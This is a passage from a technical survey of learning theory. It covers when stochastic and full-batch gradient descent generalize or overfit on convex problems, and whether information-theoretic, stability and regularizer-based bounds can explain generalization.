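The construction combines a loss that has bad minimizers with a term that steers the weights towards one of them. The loss comes from Feldman and uses a set of at least 2^n vectors of zeros and ones, any two of which differ in many places. Each training example is a random half of this set. The loss on an example is high if the weights point along one of the vectors in that half, and otherwise takes a constant minimum value.

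Any given vector is missing from all n examples with probability 2^(−n). The library is so large that, with probability above 1/2, at least one of its vectors is missing from every example. Weights that point along a missing vector have the lowest possible training loss, but their population loss is high because a new example contains that vector half the time. A library of this size fits in a space whose dimension is proportional to n. For 10,000 examples, the full construction has about 5 million weights.

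On this loss alone, SGD would stay at zero, which is a minimizer that generalizes. The simplest version of the steering term is

$$h(w)=\max\{0,\,-w(1),\,-w(2),\,\dots,\,-w(d)\}$$

At w = 0, this function has a kink where many gradients are valid. One is zero, which leaves the weights where they are, and others each raise a single weight. The proof uses the zero gradient during the first pass. Once every example has appeared, we can find a missing vector and use gradients that raise the weights where that vector has a one. After T steps, the weights have moved a distance of order η√T towards the missing vector, which gives the term η√T.

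Up to this point, the proof needs someone who knows the training set to choose the gradients. The last part removes this requirement. It adds a weight that encodes the examples used so far but barely affects the loss, and it changes the loss so that its slope depends on this weight. SGD then follows the same path whichever valid gradients it uses.

The same trick can't work in the first pass, because a vector that is missing from the examples so far has a 50% chance of appearing in the next one, and the loss on that example can then push the weights back.

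### What does the worst case lack?

Gradient descent alone therefore doesn't guarantee generalization, even on convex problems. An explanation of why it generalizes in practice has to depend on some property that practical problems have and these constructions lack.

Smoothness is one candidate, since the constructions depend on kinks. Suppose two runs of gradient descent on the loss |w| have reached 0.001 and −0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. The next step takes them to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows ninefold. This can't happen on a smooth convex loss if the steps are short enough, so the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues is much lower. With slopes of at most 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, it limits the gap after two passes over 10,000 examples to 0.04. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends such guarantees to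 SGD with momentum on smooth convex losses. It obtains the optimal rate for any number of passes if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

But kinks alone don't explain the overfitting, because ReLU networks have them too, and people train these networks for many passes without overfitting this way. In the construction, the kinks let the loss record the training set and move the weights accordingly. A loss that comes from photographs and an ordinary architecture seems unlikely to do this.

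On some problems, repeating the data helps. For linear regression with d weights, N examples and noise variance σ², *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that many passes bring the excess loss down to about σ²d/(2N), the best possible rate. After one pass, the excess loss is at least of order σ²d/N times the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which can be arbitrarily large. Kale and colleagues constructed a different problem on which k passes give an excess loss of order 1/√(Nk), so ten passes over 10,000 examples give about 0.003, compared with 0.01 after one pass. Their method trains on half the data and uses the other half to choose which pass to stop after. Even when a second pass is harmful, the result is never much worse than a single pass over half the data.

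Another possibility, the volume hypothesis, is that most solutions that fit the data generalize. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that this isn't true of convex problems in general. It gives a problem with 6n weights where, with probability at least 1/2, every solution with a training loss within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has a large excess loss, so picking one of these solutions at random would fail. One-pass SGD still succeeds because it doesn't reduce the training loss that far. This problem is a worst case, so it doesn't refute the volume hypothesis for neural networks trained on natural data.

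The same construction shows that full-batch gradient descent can overfit if it trains for too long, even at a small learning rate. Burla and Livni proved that after T steps at learning rate η, the excess loss is at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5) whenever ηT is larger than √n. With 10,000 examples, overfitting is severe by the time ηT reaches a million, while the best upper bound stops being useful once ηT reaches 10,000. Earlier lower bounds applied only to training times exponential in n.

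In May 2025, Vansover-Hager and colleagues left three questions open: how fast overfitting develops within the second pass, whether it also occurs where uniform convergence holds (as it does for linear predictors with small norm), and what happens with smooth losses. Burla and Livni's lower bounds, from February 2026, are for full-batch training and don't cover smooth losses. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) gives an upper bound on the excess loss for several passes on smooth losses, but its lower bound covers only one pass.

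### Good population loss with a large gap

Most theories of generalization try to show that the training loss and the generalization gap (population loss minus training loss) are both small. For one-pass SGD, both can be large in magnitude while the population loss is as low as any method can guarantee. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex problem on which SGD with η = 1/√n has an excess loss of order 1/√n, but its training loss is higher than its population loss by a constant, so the gap is large and negative.

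In this problem, each example has a few marked coordinates out of a huge number, and its loss rises with the weights on them. Marks are so rare that the population loss is close to zero everywhere. At each step, the loss leads SGD to put weight on a coordinate that happens to be marked in every example so far. That coordinate is almost never marked in later examples, so nothing moves the weight back. SGD ends with its weights on coordinates that are marked in many training examples but rarely in new ones. The original construction needed a number of weights exponential in n, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced this to order n log n. *The Fourth Quadrant* describes a related effect in a stylized model, where one pass of SGD at a large learning rate overshoots the label of every training example.

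Any valid bound on the size of the gap between training and population loss must be large on Koren and colleagues' problem, whether it uses stability, uniform convergence or mutual information. This includes the bound of Neu and colleagues. A one-sided bound could correctly show that the population loss is no higher than the training loss, but that wouldn't show that the population loss is low, because the training loss is high. The argument based on fresh examples does show that the population loss is low, and it doesn't use the training loss.

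For convex losses with kinks, the stability bound is of order η√T + ηT/n in every pass. After one pass over 10,000 examples at η = 0.01, it is about 1. This is the right order for the worst-case gap, but it is too large to be useful for bounding the population loss, which is within 0.01 of the best possible. From the end of the second pass on, when the fresh-example argument no longer holds, the bound also has the right order for the worst-case excess loss.

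If a network interpolates its training data, the generalization gap equals its population loss, so bounding the gap is still the right aim. The objection applies to training that uses each example about once.

### Can SGD's preference be written as a regularizer?

On linear models, gradient descent initialized at zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, as if the loss included a small penalty on the norm. It would be convenient if some penalty, or regularizer, described which solutions SGD finds in general.

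Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, showed that no single regularizer does this for all convex problems. One of their examples has two weights and a loss that is zero on the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. Elsewhere, with v the point on the half-line that minimizes the expression, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(w-v)^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}(w-v)$$

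The minimizer closest to the origin is (0, 1). But the gradient at the origin pushes both weights up, and with very small steps, gradient descent ends at about (0.19, 1). If the loss is the ordinary squared distance to the line, it ends at (0, 1). Both endpoints minimize both losses, so a regularizer that always selects the same point on the line can't explain both runs.

Dauber and colleagues also constructed a data distribution for which even a regularizer chosen for that distribution doesn't explain why SGD generalizes. Whatever the regularizer, many other solutions have a training loss and a penalty at least as low as SGD's, enough that choosing one arbitrarily could lead to overfitting on some other convex problem. To explain why SGD's solution generalizes, we would need information about the problem that the regularizer doesn't provide.

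Kale and colleagues point out that in the first result, SGD may miss the regularized optimum by only a vanishingly small amount, so it might still approximately minimize some regularized loss. If every example's loss is convex, minimizing the training loss plus a squared-norm penalty does achieve the optimal rate.

SGD can learn some problems that regularization can't. In one such problem, each training example has a label, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and marks a random half of the coordinates. The loss on an example is its label times the distance between the weights and a target, measured on the marked coordinates. On average, the positive examples outweigh the negative ones, so the population loss is convex and lowest at the target. One-pass SGD achieves an excess loss of order 1/√n.

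With enough coordinates, however, some coordinate is marked in every negative example and in no positive one. A large weight on that coordinate makes the training loss very low and the population loss high. A squared-norm penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the weights away from the target. Kale and colleagues prove that for every regularizer fixed in advance, there is a problem of this kind on which the regularized solution has a constant excess loss, even if we use the data to set the penalty's strength. The regularizer has to be fixed in advance because one that could depend arbitrarily on the training set could assign the lowest penalty to whatever SGD returned.

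They found a similar separation in a small two-layer ReLU network in which each first-layer weight is applied to only one input. For one data distribution, SGD on n training examples achieves an excess loss of order 1/√n, although the population loss isn't convex. With probability 0.9, minimizing the training loss on the same data gives a solution whose excess loss doesn't shrink as n grows.

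## Can lower bounds be proved that match these upper bounds?

Neu and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could prove lower bounds to match their upper bound. Whether such lower bounds exist depends on what we want a bound to match:

- **The gap on at least one problem.** Bounds based on mutual information pass this test.
- **The worst gap that gradient descent can have.** Bounds based on mutual information fail this test. On some convex problems they stay above a constant while the gap shrinks to zero.
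- **The gap on every problem.** For large models, no bound that uses only the training set and the trained model can pass this test. A bound that also depends on the data distribution can pass, but it may simply restate the gap.

Unless stated otherwise, the problems below have the same convex setting as in the previous section, with slopes of at most 1.

### A problem on which the bound is tight

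For these problems, Haghifam and colleagues proved that

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;S)}{n}}$$

They also found a problem on which this bound is tight up to a constant. In its simplest form, each example z is a fair coin toss, +1 or −1, and the loss is −wz for a single weight w between −1 and 1. The training loss is lowest at w = 1 if most training examples are +1, and at w = −1 if most are −1. The population loss is zero for every weight, so the gap is the average distance from zero of the mean of n coin tosses, which is about 0.80/√n. The trained weight carries one bit of information about the data, or 0.69 nats, so the bound is 1.18/√n. With 10,000 examples, the gap is 0.008 and the bound is 0.012.

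So no proof can improve this formula by more than a factor of about 1.5 for all learning methods at once. But the example uses the exact mutual information, while Neu and colleagues replace it with a sum over training steps, which can be much larger. The example therefore doesn't show that their theorem is tight.

Stability theory has a similar result. For uniformly γ-stable methods and losses bounded by a constant, the best known high-probability upper bound is of order γ + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves a lower bound of the same order. Liu and Lu knew of no earlier nontrivial lower bound, although uniform stability has been studied since 2002.

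A formula can be tight in this sense and still be far too large for gradient descent.

### How gradient descent can reveal its training set

Full-batch gradient descent has a gap of at most order 1/√n on every problem in this setting when it takes about n² steps at a learning rate of about n^(−3/2). The standard proof uses stability. Haghifam and colleagues asked whether an information-theoretic bound could give the same rate.

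They considered both ordinary mutual information and a version by Steinke and Zakynthinou that is never infinite. To define the second version, we draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much the trained weights tell an observer about the coin tosses if the observer already knows all 2n examples. It can't exceed n bits. The corresponding bound is

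$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{8\,\text{CMI}}{n}}$$

On one simple problem, the CMI is almost as large as it can be. Each example marks one of 2n² coordinates at random, and its loss is minus the weight on that coordinate. For n = 10,000, gradient descent with the settings above puts a weight of 0.01 on almost every coordinate that a training example marks and leaves the rest of the 200 million at zero. The training loss is about −0.01 and the population loss is almost zero, so the gap is about 0.01.

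But the nonzero weights amount to a list of the training examples, so an observer who knew the 20,000 candidates could use the weights to recover nearly every coin toss. The bound is therefore about 2.4, which is vacuous because the expected gap can't exceed 2 in this setting.

Virtual noise would fix the bound on this problem. If the noise is strong enough to obscure the weights, almost no information remains, while the training loss rises by only 0.01, from −0.01 to about zero. The bound is then also about 0.01. To show that noise can fail too, Haghifam and colleagues needed a problem on which it raises the loss more.

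### Why noise can't always hide the training set

In their main construction, each example z is a long list of random bits, and the loss is

$$\sum_i z(i)\,w(i)^2+\lambda\sum_i z(i)\,w(i)+\max\{0,\,w(1),\dots,w(d)\}$$

where λ is tiny and the slope is at most 4. Gradient descent takes 2n² steps from zero, with a learning rate of 1/(n√(5n)). The number of weights d is 1.5n²·2ⁿ. For n = 20, this means 800 steps at a learning rate of 0.005 and about 629 million weights.

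As in the similar construction by Amir, Koren and Livni, some coordinates are zero in every training example, here about 600 of them. Gradient descent treats them differently from the others:

1. On the other coordinates, the term with λ pushes the weights slightly below zero. The squared term keeps them from falling past −λ/2.
2. On the 600 coordinates, both of these terms vanish from the training loss. The weights there stay at zero, which makes them the largest weights.
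3. The last term of the loss has a kink at this point. One valid gradient pushes a single one of these weights down by the learning rate, to −0.005.
4. Each later step does the same to another of the 600 weights, until none are left at zero.

The population loss at the end is about half the squared length of the weight vector, or ½ × 600 × 0.005² = 0.0075. The training loss is almost zero, so the gap is also about 0.0075.

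An observer can pick out the 600 coordinates because their weights are much further from zero than the rest. A training example has a zero at every one of them, while a new example has zeros at all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The CMI is therefore of order n, its maximum. The ordinary mutual information is of order n³, because there are about n² such coordinates and identifying each one takes about n bits.

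To hide a shift of 0.005, the noise in each weight must have a standard deviation of roughly that size. A vector of 629 million such numbers has a length of about 125, but the weights have to stay in a ball of radius 1. After projection back into the ball, the weights consist almost entirely of noise, and the loss rises by about ½. To keep the noise vector shorter than 0.1, the standard deviation in each weight would have to be below 0.000004, more than a thousand times smaller than the shift.

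Haghifam and colleagues proved that the bound stays above a positive constant as n grows, whatever noise level we choose, even with full knowledge of the data distribution. The bound is the sum of the information term and the sizes of the changes in training and population loss. The same construction proves this for longer training at the smaller learning rates that also give gradient descent the optimal rate. It also makes two kinds of PAC-Bayes bound vacuous with constant probability.

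This result depends on counting the two changes in loss separately. They are almost equal here, so Neu and colleagues' penalty would be small. With enough noise, a bound with that penalty would approach the true gap, but only because of the tautology described earlier.

### Does the result depend on the huge number of weights?

With 100 training examples, the construction needs about 2 × 10³⁴ weights. No neural network is nearly that large, and the argument depends on this size, because spreading the noise over that many coordinates makes it so damaging. The theorem therefore implies little about noise in a network with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images. Haghifam and colleagues leave open how many weights such a failure requires and whether it can occur with smooth losses.

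Two later results need fewer weights and apply to every accurate learning method, including methods that add noise. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, considered methods that reach an expected excess loss of ε on every data distribution with n examples. For each method, there is a distribution on which

$$I(W;S)\ge\text{order of }\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}$$

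up to logarithms. The best methods have ε of order 1/√n, so their mutual information is at least of order d/n^3.5. This makes the bound on the gap at least of order √d/n^2.25, which exceeds the true excess loss once d is larger than about n^3.5. For 10,000 examples, that is 10¹⁴ weights, ignoring constants. Livni points out that adding noise can't avoid this. The noise either erases too little information or is so strong that the method no longer learns.

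Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a similar result for CMI. Every method that reaches an excess loss of ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution, once d is of order n² log n, which is about a billion for 10,000 examples. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, note that the conference version requires d to be of order n⁴ log n.

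The reason is easiest to see for a method that minimizes the training loss. Let each coordinate of an example z be 1/√d or −1/√d at random, and let the loss be −w·z, where w has length 1. The training loss is lowest when w points along the average of the training examples. With 10,000 examples and a billion coordinates, w·z is then about 0.01 for each training example. For a new example, w·z has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.00003. An observer can therefore tell training examples from new ones with almost no errors.

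In the actual proof, the coordinates have small unknown biases. An accurate method must return weights that point partly along the mean of the distribution. Its only information about this mean comes from its training examples, so its weights must also correlate with those examples. Attias and colleagues used this correlation to build a test that, with constant probability, identifies a constant fraction of the training examples of any accurate method that uses close to the minimum number of examples. The test rarely misidentifies a new example as a training example.

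Their lower bound on CMI can't be improved, because a method can discard all but about 1/ε² of its examples and still reach an excess loss of about ε. Even for this method, the CMI bound on the gap is of order 1/(ε√n), so it can't guarantee a gap of ε with fewer than about 1/ε⁴ examples. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, about 10,000 examples are enough to learn, but the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only with at least 100 million.

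The number of weights is still a limitation for deep learning. With 50,000 images, n² log n is about 27 billion, and the networks in the random-label experiment had fewer than two million weights. But the theorems also show that a method can reveal most of its training set without overfitting. On the problem above, the gap is

$$w\cdot(\text{training average}-\text{population average})$$

Since w has length at most 1, the gap is at most the distance between the two averages. The expected distance is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. This holds for any learning method and any number of weights, however much information the weights contain about the data. Livni makes the same point about his own construction, which uses a squared distance as the loss. The information bound fails on problems for which classical uniform convergence gives the right rate with a proof of a few lines.

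### No estimate is accurate for every data set

Gastpar and colleagues considered a stronger requirement, that a bound be close to the true error for every data distribution and learning method. They studied formulas that use only the training set and the trained model. If the class of models has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such formula can always be within about 1/8 of the true error.

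For example, suppose a network can label 100,000 images in every possible way, and each example is one of these images, drawn uniformly at random. Training on 50,000 examples produces a network that fits all of them. Consider two possibilities for the true labels:

- The network is right about every image, so its error rate is 0.
- The network is right about the training images, but the true labels of all other images are random. There are two classes, and at least half of the images are not in the training set, so the error rate is about 25% or more.

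The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula based on them gives the same number. That number must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the two cases. In general, the unavoidable error is (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 when n = d/2.

If a formula works for methods that happen to return the true labelling, it fails for about half of all combinations of true labels and methods that fit the training data exactly. An upper bound that holds for all labels has to cover those on which a method generalizes badly, so it must be loose when the method returns the true labelling.

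Gastpar and colleagues believe this applies to many bounds based on norms, margins, sharpness and compression, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Such a bound can still be tight for a particular method on photographs, but it can't be tight everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover the bound of Neu and colleagues, because that bound also depends on the training method and the gradients of the population loss.

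### Would it help to know the training method?

SGD might choose among solutions in a way that makes its error easier to predict. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also considered formulas that use a complete description of the learning method. They found that if a method learns some family of labellings well, and other labellings often produce the same training data, then no formula can reliably estimate the method's error.

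Their example uses parity functions. A parity function selects some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a learning method returns a function from a certain family of 2ⁿ parity functions whenever one of them fits the n training examples.

With probability about 0.29, the training inputs are such that exactly one function in the family fits each possible list of labels. The method then returns that function whether or not the true function belongs to the family. The error is 0 if the true function belongs and ½ if it doesn't. Someone who knows the method and the training set can't tell which case applies, so any estimate of the error must be wrong by at least ¼ in one of them. If the two cases are equally likely, the estimate is wrong by at least that much at least 14% of the time.

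The result is stronger with more classes. With 11 possible labels, the error is either 0 or 10/11, and no estimate can be within 0.45 of it more than 60% of the time for every true function, compared with 50% for choosing between 0 and 10/11 by coin toss. Parity functions have some bearing on practical learning because neural networks can represent them, and SGD provably learns suitable families of them with some architectures.

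An assumption about the data avoids the problem. If we know that the true function belongs to the favoured family, the estimate 0 is always right. For photographs, we would need an assumption that holds for the true labels but rules out the alternatives on which the trained network does badly. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state such an assumption, or restrict the bound to learning methods that can't learn families of this kind.

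A bound that depends on the data distribution can even be exact. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training set, and an observer is told only whether it misclassifies each of two examples, one from the training set and one new. If it misclassifies one, that example must be the new one, so the observer gains one bit of information. Otherwise, the observer learns nothing about which example is new. The average information in bits therefore equals the error rate on new examples for every distribution. But this information is just the error rate in different units, and we would need new examples to measure it.

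### Bounds that recover the correct rate

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, responded to the negative results for gradient descent by combining information with stability. The usual proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the loss itself, so the bound contains the range of the loss, which doesn't shrink as n grows. Wang and Mao apply it to the change in loss when we replace one training example and retrain. For a β-uniformly stable method, they prove that

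$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{I_i}$$

I_i measures how well an observer who sees two trained networks and one example can tell which network trained on that example. The networks' training sets differ only in the i-th example, and the observer sees one of its two versions. I_i is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, so the bound is at most about 1.18β.

The table compares the bounds on two of the problems above, with 10,000 examples.

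| | Each example marks a coordinate | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Information alone (smaller of the two bounds) | 2.4 | 0.012 |
| Uniform stability alone | 0.010 | 2 |
| Wang and Mao | at most 0.012 | at most 0.016 |

On the first problem, replacing one example changes any loss by at most about 0.01, so stability alone gives a good bound. On the coin tosses, one example can change which side has the majority and flip the weight from 1 to −1. Stability alone is then useless, but the weight contains very little information about any single toss. The combined bound works on both problems, but it is no better on either than the more suitable of the two older bounds.

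This may not help with neural networks that interpolate their training data. Wang and Mao note that interpolating methods tend to be unstable, because fitting every example exactly makes the result sensitive to each one. So they question whether information bounds for deep learning need the stability approach.

Sefidgaran and colleagues recover the rate on the problems of Attias and colleagues without assuming stability. They replace the trained weights with a compressed version, made by projecting the weights onto a random low-dimensional space and adding noise. Because the loss is linear, the projection preserves the gap on average. A single dimension is enough for these problems, and one noisy number can hold little information about the training set. The resulting bound is 8/√n for every learning method and any number of weights. The rate is correct, but the bound is eight times the one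 we get directly from the distance between the training average and the population average.

They also used a version with more dimensions to argue that memorization isn't necessary for a small gap. For any method on this problem, the compressed weights have almost the same expected gap, and no observer can reliably identify a large share of the training examples from them. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues' theorem, which requires the weights to stay in the ball, because the compressed weights can be much longer.

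Peng and colleagues took a different approach. As in their bound for neural networks, they shift the final weights, but here they use a separate shift for each training example. It moves the weights to the average that training would produce if we kept the other n − 1 examples and redrew this one. Given the other examples, the shifted weights contain no information about the missing one, so the information term is exactly zero. The remaining penalty is at most

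$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\,\big\|W-\mathbb E[W\mid\text{the other examples}]\big\|$$

One form of stability measures how far a single example moves the final weights. For gradient descent with T steps at learning rate η, this distance is at most 8η√T + 8ηT/n. With n² steps and a learning rate of n^(−3/2), the bound is 16/√n, twice what the standard stability proof gives.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the information terms vanish, both here and in their experiments with neural networks. They interpret the result as showing that an accurate method with high information is close to a hypothetical "oracle" method with low information. But nobody could run the oracle on real data, because it averages over a redrawn example, which requires knowing the data distribution. The 1/√n rate comes entirely from the limited effect of one example on the weights. For convex losses,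 theorists can derive this limit from the learning rate and the number of steps.
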